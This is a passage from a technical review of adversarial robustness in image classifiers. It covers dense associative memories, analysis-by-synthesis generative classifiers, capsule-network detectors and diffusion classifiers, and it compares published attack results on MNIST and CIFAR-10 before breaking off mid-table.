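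For other powers, the difference is approximately 2b × n × aⁿ⁻¹ when b is much smaller than a, which is usually true because 784 pixels contribute to the overlap and only ten labels to the rest. Krotov and Hopfield concluded that a dense associative memory with one update is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, whose units raise their positive inputs to the power n − 1. Each memory is one hidden unit, with its 784 pixel values as incoming weights and its ten label values as outgoing weights. The model with n = 2 is thus an ordinary ReLU network with 2,000 hidden units, so it is a reasonable substitute for the small networks in earlier MNIST experiments.

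### From shared features to whole digits

All four models classified the MNIST test digits accurately, with error rates of 1.51% for n = 2, 1.44% for n = 3, 1.61% for n = 20 and 1.80% for n = 30. The best published error rate for a comparable network with standard training was 1.6%. The models' memories looked very different despite their similar error rates.

At n = 2 and n = 3, a memory displayed as a picture is a pattern of light and dark areas that could help to recognise several digits, but it does not look like a digit itself. Towards the end of training, most label weights are close to +1 or −1, so Krotov and Hopfield could count the classes that each memory supports. At small n, most memories support three to five classes.

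At n = 20, many memories are recognisable digits, with pale margins along the strokes where the weights are near zero because those pixels are inked in some people's handwriting and blank in others'. At n = 30, most memories show a whole digit or a large part of one, and more than 40% support a single class. A memory that resembles a whole member of one class is a prototype. It is a blurred composite constructed by training, not a copy of one training digit.

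The number of memories that determine a classification also changes with n. For each test digit, Krotov and Hopfield found the memory with the largest contribution and counted the others that contributed at least 0.9 times as much. There were often many at small n, but at n = 30 more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test digits had no other memory that contributed this much.

### What the exponent does to the gradient

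In the hidden-layer form, the score S_α for a class is a sum over memories, where each memory contributes its label weight for that class times the (n − 1)th power of its overlap with the picture. If a memory's overlap is 0.9 times the best memory's, its label weight counts 0.9 times as much as the best memory's at n = 2, but only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05 times as much at n = 30.

An attack follows the slope of the score, not the score itself, and taking the slope lowers the exponent by one. For pixel i,

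∂S_α / ∂v_i = (n − 1) Σ_μ ξ_α^μ (overlap_μ)ⁿ⁻² ξ_i^μ

where ξ_α^μ is the label weight and ξ_i^μ is the memory's value at that pixel. The gradient is therefore a weighted stack of the memories' own pictures, and the overlaps set the weights:

| Overlap relative to the best memory | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
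| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

At n = 2, every memory with a positive overlap gets full weight, however poorly it matches the picture. If one memory matches best and a hundred others each have 0.7 of its overlap, the hundred together outweigh it by 100 to 1. At n = 30, their combined weight is less than half a percent of the best match's weight.

The perturbation follows the gradient, as in the shortest-step rule. At n = 2, it combines hundreds of shared features with positive and negative signs and looks like clutter. At n = 30, it consists mainly of a few whole digits.

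In a simplified case with n = 30, only two memories matter, a prototype 4 that supports only "4" and a prototype 9 that supports only "9". Changing a 4 into a 9 means subtracting the prototype 4 and adding the prototype 9. If the image's overlap with the 9 starts at 0.9 times its overlap with the 4, the early steps subtract the 4 about nineteen times as strongly as they add the 9. As the 4 fades, the two overlaps move closer until they are equal at the boundary, where both prototypes have the same weight, as in the two-template classifier. Adding the 9 also makes later additions of it stronger, since a 5% rise in its overlap almost quadruples its weight.

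The exponent n doesn't guarantee a readable image on its own. If the best-matching memory were a speckled pattern, a model that relied only on that memory would still produce speckle. To blend digits, a model needs memories that look like digits and a rule that lets only a few of them affect the result. In these models, both appear as n grows, because a model that takes its answer from one memory has to store everything about the digit in that memory.

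### Walking to the crossing point

Attacks such as the fast gradient sign method usually produce images somewhere beyond the decision boundary. Krotov and Hopfield wanted images exactly on it, to check whether images on the model's boundary between two classes also looked halfway between those classes to a person.

They defined ten objectives, one for each digit. The objective for class α is small when the model's output is +1 for α and −1 for every other class:

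C_α = Σ_γ (Y_γ − t_γ)²ᵐ

where t_γ is the wanted output for class γ, and m is a setting that controls how heavily large deviations count. The procedure has four steps:

1. Classify a test digit and note the model's first and second choices.
2. Compute the gradient of the second choice's objective with respect to the pixels, and move the picture a small fixed distance downhill.
3. Repeat. The second choice's objective falls, and the first choice's rises. Save the picture where the two are equal.
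4. Continue until the second choice's objective stops falling, and save the final picture too.

The two objectives cross at the decision boundary. The other eight outputs add the same amount to both objectives, so the two are equal only when the outputs for the first and second choice are equal. The method needs many more steps than a single-step attack, but the step size matters little as long as it is small. Krotov and Hopfield used the second choice as the target for convenience and reported similar results for other targets.

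Krotov and Hopfield printed three examples for each model, each with the original digit, the boundary picture and the final picture. For n = 2 and n = 3, the boundary picture is nearly the original, with a little speckle that barely resembles the target digit. For n = 30, some boundary pictures look like two digits morphed into one shape. Others show the original with a second, fainter digit laid over it, which they called a "ghost". The final pictures become more digit-like as n increases.

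Nothing in the design of the four models was specific to images. Each pixel connects to every memory, and the design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours, so the models would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every MNIST picture in the same way. The connected strokes in a ghost digit therefore come from regularities in the training digits. Krotov and Hopfield trained the models only to label pictures, not to generate them.

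The procedure does not limit the size of the perturbations, and Krotov and Hopfield did not report how large they were. The pictures suggest that the boundary lies further from the original image at n = 30 than at n = 2, but without L2 or L-infinity sizes we cannot tell how much further, or compare these models with classifiers tested under a fixed perturbation limit.

### Digits grown from noise

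The same descent can start from random grey noise instead of a digit, which makes it a search for fooling images. Krotov and Hopfield ran this search towards each of the ten classes. It produced unrecognisable patterns with n = 2 and n = 3, much like those that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, but plausible handwritten digits with n = 20 and n = 30.

They then made 1,000 such images with each model, 100 per digit, and tested all four models on them. They set the steepness of the softmax so that perfect outputs give a confidence of 98.5%, in line with the models' error rate of about 1.5%. A model that scores all ten digits equally has a confidence of 10%.

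Images from the n = 2 model gave an average confidence of 98.5% in both the n = 2 and n = 3 models, but 10% in the n = 20 and n = 30 models. Images from the n = 3 model gave almost the same results. The update rule suggests why the high-n models assign no digit more confidence than another. A shapeless pattern overlaps only weakly with any whole-digit memory, and raising a weak overlap to a high power reduces it to almost nothing, so all ten outputs are close to zero. Digits from the n = 30 model, by contrast, gave at least 96.8% confidence in every model.

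Krotov and Hopfield took this as evidence that high-n models are closer to human vision. But in the table, the n = 30 model's average confidence in the digits grown by the n = 20 model was only 25.2%, which fits that interpretation badly because those digits are easy to read. The shared steepness of 3.2 may explain part of the low confidence, because the n = 30 model needed a steepness of 26 for its confidence to match its error rate. Krotov and Hopfield reported that the results were qualitatively similar when each model used its own steepness, but they did not include those numbers.

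### Do the boundary images fool other models?

For a second transfer test, Krotov and Hopfield altered all 10,000 test digits with each model, this time stopping one step past the boundary. They then measured how often each of the four models mislabelled the altered digits:

| Model that made the images | Error of n = 2 | Error of n = 3 | Error of n = 20 | Error of n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 98.9% | 50.7% | 9.07% | 3.44% |
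| n = 3 | 33.9% | 99% | 8.71% | 3.32% |
| n = 20 | 45.3% | 63.7% | 98.9% | 5.77% |
| n = 30 | 37.6% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 98.8% |
| Unaltered digits | 1.51% | 1.44% | 1.61% | 1.80% |

By construction, each model mislabels nearly all of its own images; the exceptions are those where its second choice is the correct answer. The speckled images from the low-n models often fool other low-n models but hardly affect the n = 30 model, which still classifies about 97% of them correctly. Images from the n = 30 model fool the other three between 38% and 57% of the time. Krotov and Hopfield did not see these errors as a weakness of those models, since a picture with features of two digits has no clearly correct label.

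The table is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The low-n images stop just past a nearby boundary, so their perturbations are probably much smaller than those of the n = 30 images. A smaller perturbation is less likely to fool any other model, whatever it looks like. A fairer test would scale the speckle up to the same magnitude as the ghost digits and repeat the comparison. Still, the speckle does fool the other low-n model a third to a half of the time, so magnitude probably isn't the whole explanation.

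The n = 20 row also complicates the comparison with people. The n = 30 model correctly assigns the original label to 94% of the pictures on the n = 20 model's boundary. If those pictures look halfway between two digits, the n = 30 model's labels do not match what people see. If they still look like the original digit, the n = 20 model's boundary is in the wrong place by human standards. Both models have memories that look like digits, so having recognisable memories does not determine where a model's boundary lies.

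Krotov and Hopfield suggested using a high-n model as a guard for a more accurate but more vulnerable one. If the guard has low confidence in its label for a picture, the system rejects the picture. If the guard has high confidence but gives a different label from the other model, the system uses the other model's label. This rule would block fooling images, but it could let speckled adversarial examples through. Suppose an attacker adds speckle to a 3 so that the vulnerable model labels it "8". The guard, like the n = 30 model in the table, would probably still label it "3" with high confidence, so the system would output "8".

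### How strong is the evidence?

Krotov and Hopfield wrote that the boundary images look ambiguous to human subjects. They based this on their own inspection of the images, of which they printed three per model, and did not test other viewers. A picture on the boundary between 3 and 8 would be ambiguous if people split between the two labels, or if each person hesitated. If the second digit were visible but too faint to affect anyone's answer, the picture would clearly show features of both classes without being ambiguous. The printed images are good evidence that the classes blend, but they don't show where people would place the boundary.

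The models were also small, with one hidden layer, and Krotov and Hopfield trained them only on MNIST. MNIST digits are centred on plain backgrounds, so a few hundred whole-digit patterns can cover most handwriting. Dogs can appear in any position, pose and light, so 2,000 whole-picture memories probably could not cover them in the same way. In the journal version, Krotov and Hopfield added the qualification "at least on a simple MNIST data set". They proposed combining their training method with convolutional layers, which detect the same local pattern anywhere in a picture. In the talk *Dense Associative Memories and Deep Learning*, Krotov discussed feeding the output of such layers into the memories as a potential way to reduce adversarial errors.

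The exponent may not have caused the whole change. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and Krotov and Hopfield considered their own explanation similar, since a high power makes a model strongly nonlinear. But they found that ordinary networks whose hidden units had a higher power did better than ReLU networks and worse than dense associative memories with the full update rule, which suggests that nonlinearity alone is not enough. They gave no figures and did not explain the difference. It is puzzling because the two kinds of model are nearly equivalent when the label weights are small compared with the overlaps, so the approximation or some detail of the training must matter.

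One such detail is the setting m in the training objective. In the 2016 recipe, which the later experiments reused, Krotov and Hopfield set m to 2, 3 or 4 for small n and to about 30 for n = 20 and n = 30. A large m makes training concentrate on the digits with the worst outputs. They say this tends to move the boundary away from digits that the model only just classifies correctly. That alone could make the perturbations larger and more visible. Training the n = 2 model with a large m, or the n = 30 model with a small one, would help separate the effects of m and n, but they reported no such comparison.

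High powers can also cause numerical overflow. If every pixel and every memory value is 1 or −1, a perfect match has an overlap of 784. Its thirtieth power is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, but the single-precision numbers common in machine learning only go up to roughly 3 × 10³⁸. In *Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) modified the calculation to reduce this problem and showed that this does not change the network's behaviour. With their version, the best training settings hardly depend on n, which would make low and high powers easier to compare fairly. Their work concerns numerical precision and training settings, not adversarial attacks.

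Raising n helps only up to a point. As n goes to infinity, only the best-matching memory counts, and the model becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier also produces blends, but Krotov and Hopfield expected it to generalise poorly to new digits. They therefore recommended a large but finite n, at which shared features still contribute but prototypes have more influence. Even at finite values, raising n may reduce accuracy, since the n = 30 model made 36 more mistakes on the 10,000 test digits than the n = 3 model.

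### A theory of why prototypes resist attack

*Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* analyses a simpler problem in which the robustness of these memories can be calculated. A "teacher" network holds one hidden pattern and generates noisy examples of it. A "student" network stores the examples and is tested on whether it can recover the hidden pattern from a damaged copy. The damaged copy corresponds to the test image in Krotov and Hopfield's models, and the stored examples to the learned memories.

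When the noise is strong, each example has almost no overlap with the hidden pattern, and the student can find it only by combining a great many of them. *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) compares this situation to the feature regime at small n. An attacker now replaces a fraction ε of the damaged copy's entries with entries from one stored example. The pull towards the hidden pattern is proportional to ηα(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, where α measures the number of examples and η depends on the noise. The pull towards the single example is proportional to εⁿ⁻¹. The student still recovers the hidden pattern as long as ε stays below

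ε* = r / (1 + r), with r = (ηα)^(1/(n−1))

For n = 4, ηα = 1 gives a limit of one half. The limit falls to one third with an eighth as many examples and rises to two thirds with eight times as many. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula. Random changes are far less effective than entries from a stored example, because they have almost no overlap with anything in the memory.

When the noise is weak, every example closely resembles the hidden pattern, so an attacker who moves the student to one of the examples only brings it close to the right answer. This case is the counterpart of the prototype regime, and the calculation explains why memories that resemble the hidden pattern are hard to exploit.

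This reasoning holds only because the teacher has a single pattern. With two classes, an attacker could move a 4 towards a stored 9, and the model would misclassify it. Ghost digits arise this way, and the method worked on nearly all of the test digits when Krotov and Hopfield attacked the n = 30 model directly. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a full description of misclassification would require a teacher with at least two patterns. Thériault's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, which includes this analysis, still describes the theoretical basis of adversarial attacks as unclear.

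Prototypes do not require a high exponent. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) shows that they can form in a classic Hopfield network, where n = 2, trained with Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units that have the same value in a stored pattern. When the network stored many similar examples, it lost the individual ones and settled on an unstored pattern that represented the group. More examples, and more similar ones, made this pattern more stable. These prototypes are resting states of the whole network, while Krotov and Hopfield's are the weights of single hidden units, so the result does not predict ghost digits at n = 2. It does suggest that prototype formation depends on the learning rule and the data as well as the exponent.

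### Recalling a pattern is not the same as labelling it

Several guarantees for dense associative memories cover recall but not adversarial examples. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) studied networks of finite size, whereas earlier theory mostly assumed infinitely many units and random patterns. The network stores patterns of N units each and updates one unit at a time, with N updates making up a sweep. If the stored patterns are different enough and the starting state is close enough to one of them, the network reaches that pattern after a number of sweeps that grows only logarithmically with N.

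Gaikwad also allowed an adversary to keep corrupting units while recall is under way. The bound on the fraction of units that the adversary may corrupt per sweep is

ρ < ½ × (1/n − 2(n − 1)p / Nⁿ⁻¹)

The guaranteed tolerance is below 1/(2n) of the units per sweep, even with very few stored patterns. For a network of 784 units, the limit is just under 196 units at n = 2, about 130 at n = 3 and 13 at n = 30. This tolerance shrinks as n grows, but Krotov and Hopfield's high-n classifiers were the hardest to fool with adversarial images made using other models.

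The two results are compatible. Gaikwad's figure is a worst-case guarantee, which he describes as conservative for finite networks, so real networks may tolerate more. It also concerns recall, which requires the network to return to one particular stored pattern, while classification requires only the right label. A damaged 4 that settles into a different stored 4 is classified correctly even though recall has failed. A network may also restore every stored digit after heavy damage and still have a decision boundary very close to a new 4 that resembles none of its stored patterns, because the recall guarantee covers only states that start near a stored pattern.

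## Classifiers that model how each class looks

Krotov and Hopfield trained their memories only to label digits, and the whole-digit pictures appeared as a side effect. A generative classifier contains such pictures by design, because it models how images of each class look. It then picks the class that best accounts for the input. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class y given picture x is proportional to p(x|y), the likelihood of that picture among members of the class, times the overall frequency of the class. An ordinary network learns to predict the label directly, without modeling p(x|y).

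*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents a generative classifier for digits called analysis by synthesis, or ABS. To label a picture, ABS looks for the closest imitation of it that its model of each class can generate.

### Ten decoders and a search

ABS uses variational autoencoders. Each has an encoder network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder network that turns a code back into a picture. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that codes typical of that curve decode to ordinary pictures. Schott and colleagues trained ten autoencoders, one for each digit, using only pictures of that digit. Each code has just eight numbers to represent all the ways people write the digit.

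Labelling a new picture takes four steps:

1. For each digit, the program tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one whose decoded picture fits best.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It scores the digit by how closely the reconstruction matches the picture, minus a penalty for an unusual code.
4. It turns the ten scores into probabilities and reports the digit with the highest one.

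Schott and colleagues used the encoders only in training and replaced them with the search afterwards, because the encoders are ordinary networks that an attacker could mislead.

The score for class c is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ] + constant

where z is the code, G_c(z) is the picture that the decoder for class c makes from it, K(z) is the penalty, and σ sets how heavily pixel errors count.

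The fourth step differs slightly from softmax, because the program adds a small constant to every exponentiated score before dividing. If no digit fits the picture, the constants dominate and all ten probabilities approach 10%. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and changing the image to raise the probability of a chosen digit. With a plain network, and with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, this produced fooling images with over 90% confidence. ABS gave no such confident answers. Adding the constant to a plain network did not prevent them.

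### Why the attack draws a second digit

Take a 4 that an attacker wants to turn into a 9, and let F = ℓ₄ − ℓ₉. Changing the picture also changes the best codes, which looks like a complication. But at the best code the score is at a maximum, so a tiny shift in the code has no first-order effect, and we can treat both reconstructions as fixed. The penalty does not involve the picture at all. The slope of ℓ_c is then (G_c − x)/σ², and subtracting one slope from the other gives

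∇F = (G₄ − G₉) / σ²

The picture x cancels out, so by the shortest-step rule the perturbation is a multiple of G₉ − G₄. It adds the best-fitting 9 and subtracts the best-fitting 4.

A nearest-neighbour classifier has a gradient of the same form, with stored digits in place of reconstructions, but ABS fits both reconstructions to the input. Its search finds the 9 that most resembles this particular 4, with a similar slant and stroke width, so the two reconstructions should differ mainly at the gap that distinguishes a 4 from a 9. A stored 9 in someone else's handwriting would also differ in many other places. Speckle could enter the gradient only if a decoder could draw it, and a decoder that takes only eight numbers as input has little capacity to do so.

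Suppose the best reconstruction of the picture as a 4 is at an L2 distance of 3 from it, the best reconstruction as a 9 is at a distance of 5, and the two reconstructions are 4 apart. Without the penalties, F is (25 − 9)/(2σ²) = 8/σ² and the gradient's length is 4/σ², so the boundary is 8/4 = 2 away. The shortest step to it adds half the difference between the reconstructions, so the boundary image is the original plus a half-strength 9 minus a half-strength 4. In practice the codes readjust as the picture changes, so the true path bends slightly.

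### How the classifiers compared on MNIST

A failed attack doesn't show that a classifier is robust, since a better attack might succeed. Schott and colleagues therefore ran a large collection of attacks on each classifier and kept the smallest successful perturbation for every picture. They measured perturbation size in L2, L-infinity and L0, the number of pixels changed. Some of the attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, don't use gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the classifier mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping it mislabelled.

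| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Median L2 distance | Accuracy at L2 1.5 | Median L-infinity distance | Accuracy at L-infinity 0.3 | Median pixels changed (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% | 9 |
| Plain network, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 0.9 | 3% | 0.34 | 64% | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 53% | 0.19 | 22% | 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 | 35% | 0.34 | 88% | 4 |
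| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 8% | 22 |
| ABS, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 99.0% | 1.3 | 39% | 0.44 | 77% | 36 |

Under L2, fooling ABS took perturbations about twice as large as fooling the plain network, and ABS lost little or no accuracy on ordinary digits. The plain network's altered digits looked almost unchanged, while some of the nearest-neighbour classifier's looked partway between two digits. Schott and colleagues described the ABS images as close to the perceptual boundary between the original digit and the new one. Like Krotov and Hopfield, they judged this themselves and did not test other viewers.

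Their Latent Descent attack, designed for ABS, could have produced the blends by itself, because it repeatedly moves the picture 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction under a wrong class. But two attacks that have no digit to copy were stronger. The median distance on ABS was 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.4 for an attack with numerically estimated gradients, against 2.7 for Latent Descent. The gradient formula also predicts blends even when the attack doesn't aim for them.

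ABS did badly under L-infinity. Changes of at most 0.23 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify half the digits, and it classified only 8% correctly when changes of up to 0.3 were allowed. Its score depends on squared distance, so small changes to many pixels add up quickly. If 100 pixels separate two digits, as in the earlier two-template example, changing each by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 3, which is more than the median L2 distance needed to change ABS's answer.

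Rounding the pixels reversed the result. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding at 0.5 erases any change too small to push a pixel past that threshold. But rounding makes the classifier less robust under L2, because an attacker can now turn a blank pixel into a 1 by raising it only to 0.5, half the change otherwise needed. The median L2 distance to an adversarial example fell from 2.3 to 1.3.

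### Robust, visible and meaningless

The network of Mądry and colleagues was the most robust classifier in this comparison at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the budget it had trained on. The changes in its adversarial examples were plainly visible, but Schott and colleagues could make little sense of them. They saw marks on the digit that did not form another digit.

The rounding experiment suggests how a network can be robust without learning much about the shapes of digits. A plain network with rounded pixels kept 64% accuracy at 0.3 and had the same median L-infinity distance as the network of Mądry and colleagues. A network can learn to do something similar to rounding, which protects it against small changes to many pixels but not against large changes to a few. Changing four pixels was enough to change the Mądry network's label for half of the digits, fewer than the plain network needed.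 Concentrated changes are also easy to see. Turning two blank pixels fully dark adds two visible dots, and this change has an L2 size of 1.41, about the median for the Mądry network.

So robustness to perturbations bounded in one norm does not guarantee that adversarial examples will be blends, at least on MNIST. The measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5 for their network, and one gradient-based attack in Schott and colleagues' collection gave 4.8. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted label, reduced it to 1.4. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) used a stronger attack to reduce it to 1.15, barely above the plain network's 1.1.

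### A distance that no attack can beat

ABS also allows a guarantee against every attack. A perturbation of L2 size ε changes the distance from the picture to any reconstruction by at most ε. In the example above, the closest 4 is at distance 3 from the picture and the closest 9 is at distance 5. After a perturbation smaller than 1, the 4 is still less than 4 away and every 9 is more than 4 away, so the label stays 4. The actual boundary in that example is at distance 2, so the guarantee covers half of the distance to it.

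The mean guaranteed L2 distance over the MNIST test digits was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for the rounded version. The best earlier guarantee that Schott and colleagues cite, for a network with comparable accuracy, was 0.48. The median guarantee under L-infinity was only 0.06.

The guarantee assumes that the search has found the closest picture each decoder can make. Schott and colleagues think it nearly always does, since the space of codes is smooth and has only eight dimensions, but they did not prove it. The guaranteed distance is also smaller than the 1.1 at which attacks typically fool a plain network, so the proof alone does not establish that ABS is more robust. That claim depends on attacks having failed to find any adversarial example closer than 2.3.

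### Capsule networks and deflected attacks

A design that needs less computation labels the picture first, then tries to redraw it. In a capsule network, the last layer has one group of units, or capsule, for each class. The length of a capsule's output vector measures how strongly the class is present, and its direction describes details such as pose. A second network redraws the input using only the capsule with the longest vector. If an attacker adds speckle to a 4 so that the "9" capsule has the longest vector, the redrawn picture should match the input poorly.

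*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that flags a picture if the L2 distance between the picture and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of ordinary pictures are also flagged. On MNIST, projected gradient descent gave 86% of pictures the label that the attacker wanted, and the detector flagged essentially all of those pictures.

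Those attacks were not designed to evade the alarm. Qin and colleagues then wrote one that alternates between a step towards the target label and a step that reduces the reconstruction error. On MNIST, 33.7% of attempts against the capsule network both got the target label and escaped detection, compared with 71.2% against a conventional network with a simpler version of the alarm. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, 79.2% of attempts against the capsule network succeeded.

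But many of the pictures that escaped detection looked like the target digit. This makes sense because the attacker needs a picture that the second network can redraw from the target's capsule, and that network has learned to draw only members of the target class from it. The capsule network can base its label on any features, whereas the label in ABS depends on the reconstruction, but the need to pass the later check pushes the picture towards a blend. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the attack's success varied much more between pairs of classes with the capsule network than with conventional networks, and it tended to be higher for garments that look alike.

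Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this the aim of their design. They call an attack deflected if the altered picture looks like the target class to people, so that the network's answer is no longer a mistake. They kept the original alarm and added two more. One goes off if a losing capsule reconstructs the picture better than the winning one. The other feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and goes off if the label changes.

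To find out what people saw, the study recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label 1,500 house-number images, with five people per image and no time limit. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. For the capsule network, the study used only altered images that had fooled the classifier and passed all three alarms. For a conventional network of similar design, the images only had to fool the classifier. Some attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker could use the network's own gradients. In the black-box attacks, the attacker had to make the images on a substitute network and hope that they would also fool the target network.

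For black-box attacks, people gave the target label to 69.7% of the capsule network's images and 14.3% of the conventional network's. According to the method description, these are percentages of the images that all five people labelled identically, but the paper's conclusion presents them as if they were the share of all undetected black-box attacks that people unanimously assigned to the target class. If the method description is correct, the figures exclude every image the labellers disagreed on, which would include the most evenly blended ones.

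The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because nothing filtered the conventional network's images. Only 37.0% of the black-box attacks designed to evade the alarms fooled the capsule network, and the alarms then removed some of those. Images that resemble the target are the most likely to survive such a filter. The result is therefore good evidence that attacks which beat the whole system often change what people see, but weaker evidence that the capsule classifier's own gradients are perceptually aligned. Qin and colleagues also found that people chose the target less often for white-box attacks, in which the attacker follows those gradients directly.

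On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues reported that the altered photographs did not consistently resemble the target class, but were just harder to recognise than the originals. They printed one deflected image per class, chosen from attacks with a larger budget of 25.

### When the gradients are hard to follow

One objection to all of these results is that the attacks may have missed closer adversarial examples. If a classifier's gradients are missing, random or misleading, a gradient-based search will fail even when an adversarial example is close by. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has made many defences look stronger than they were. It could also change how the adversarial images look. If the search misses a nearby speckled example and stops at a distant blend, the blend doesn't show what images at the nearest part of the boundary look like.

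ABS may look more robust than it is, because its answer comes from 8,000 random trials and 50 steps of optimisation, which an attacker cannot easily differentiate. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give the model an unfair advantage, so they included attacks that need no gradients and planned to release the trained model for others to attack.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) describes several related classifiers built on variational autoencoders. It argues that gradient masking was unlikely to explain their robustness, because attacks without gradients did worse than attacks with them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve other published defences and the most robust of these classifiers. That classifier scored each class by summing four terms, including a reconstruction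 error and the output of a small network that predicted the label from the latent code. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the label prediction varied much between classes. When they attacked that term alone, accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The classifier was generative in form, but an ordinary label predictor made its decisions. ABS has no label predictor, and its score consists only of the reconstruction error and the penalty, so this shortcut would not work on it. It is less clear whether some other attack would. Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to find out whether their methods carry over to ABS. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) includes ABS in a comparison, but takes the numbers from the original paper and treats them as upper bounds on its robustness, which is a sensible way to read the 2.3.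 The guaranteed 0.690 does not depend on any attack, so this doubt does not apply to it.

Capsule networks proved less robust than the standard attack had suggested. They combine the "votes" of earlier units through an iterative procedure called routing, which Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected was obscuring the gradients. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, they therefore skipped routing and attacked the votes directly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, this reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%, compared with 17.3% under the standard attack. Against the 2019 alarm on clothing pictures, it raised the share of attacks that succeeded undetected from 78.2% to 86.1%. Gu, Wu and Tresp did not test the three-alarm system of 2020.

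The new attack changed accuracy much more than it changed how the images looked. Gu and colleagues saw no obvious difference between its images and those from the old attack, and some of the undetected images still came to look like members of the target class. The capsule networks were less robust than they had seemed, but the blends were not just a product of a weak attack.

### Why photographs were harder

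In a preliminary test, ABS labelled only 54% of unattacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. More powerful generative models improved the accuracy but lost the robustness. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained models that compute the exact likelihood of a picture under each class. Their best version reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. They rejected any picture with an unusually low likelihood, then ran a Boundary Attack adapted to avoid rejection. The attack never succeeded on MNIST with perturbations of L2 norm up to 1.5, but it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 0.13.

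Fetaya and colleagues mixed pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the models gave the mixtures a far lower likelihood than real digits, but on CIFAR-10 they gave the mixtures a higher likelihood than real photographs. Because even a half-and-half blend of two photographs had a high likelihood, an attack could pass through such blends on the way from one class to another.

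Part of the trouble is that training hardly rewards these models for getting the class right. Fetaya and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model needed 3.53 bits to encode each of a photograph's 3,072 values, or over 10,000 bits in total, and knowing which of the ten classes the photograph belongs to can save at most 3.3 of them. The model can therefore become very good at predicting textures and backgrounds while learning almost nothing about what distinguishes a cat from a dog. They also constructed an example in which a nearly perfect generative model can still be fooled on about half of its inputs, so modeling the data well does not guarantee robustness in general.

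The mixtures were not the whole explanation. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) built a model that did rate mixtures as unlikely and labelled 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, about as many as an ordinary network. Under attack with a budget of 8, it mislabelled all 216 photographs tested.

Zimmermann and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the contrast with ABS. The first is that pixel-by-pixel distance roughly tracks visual similarity on MNIST but not on photographs. The second is that ABS compresses each digit to eight numbers, while their model keeps as many dimensions as the image has. They attribute the idea that robustness needs a bottleneck like the one in ABS to a paper by Chen, Xie and Zhu on breaking defences built on generative models.

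The gradient formula is consistent with the second reason. In ABS, the gradient of the difference between two class scores can only change an image along the difference between two digits that the decoders can draw. A model without a bottleneck is not restricted in this way. Its gradient is the difference between two slopes, one per class, and each slope has some error at all 3,072 input values. If the errors do not cancel, they appear as speckle, and the true difference between the classes may be faint by comparison.

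### Diffusion classifiers

Current generative classifiers use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To classify an input, the program adds noise to it, runs the model to remove the noise on the assumption that the picture shows a cat, then a dog, and so on, and measures the error each time. It averages the errors over many noise levels and picks the class with the smallest average. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) defines the score for a class as minus the weighted squared distance between the input and its denoised version under that class. This is close to the ABS score, but with denoising in place of the search.

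Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested the idea on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs with the usual L-infinity budget of 8:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
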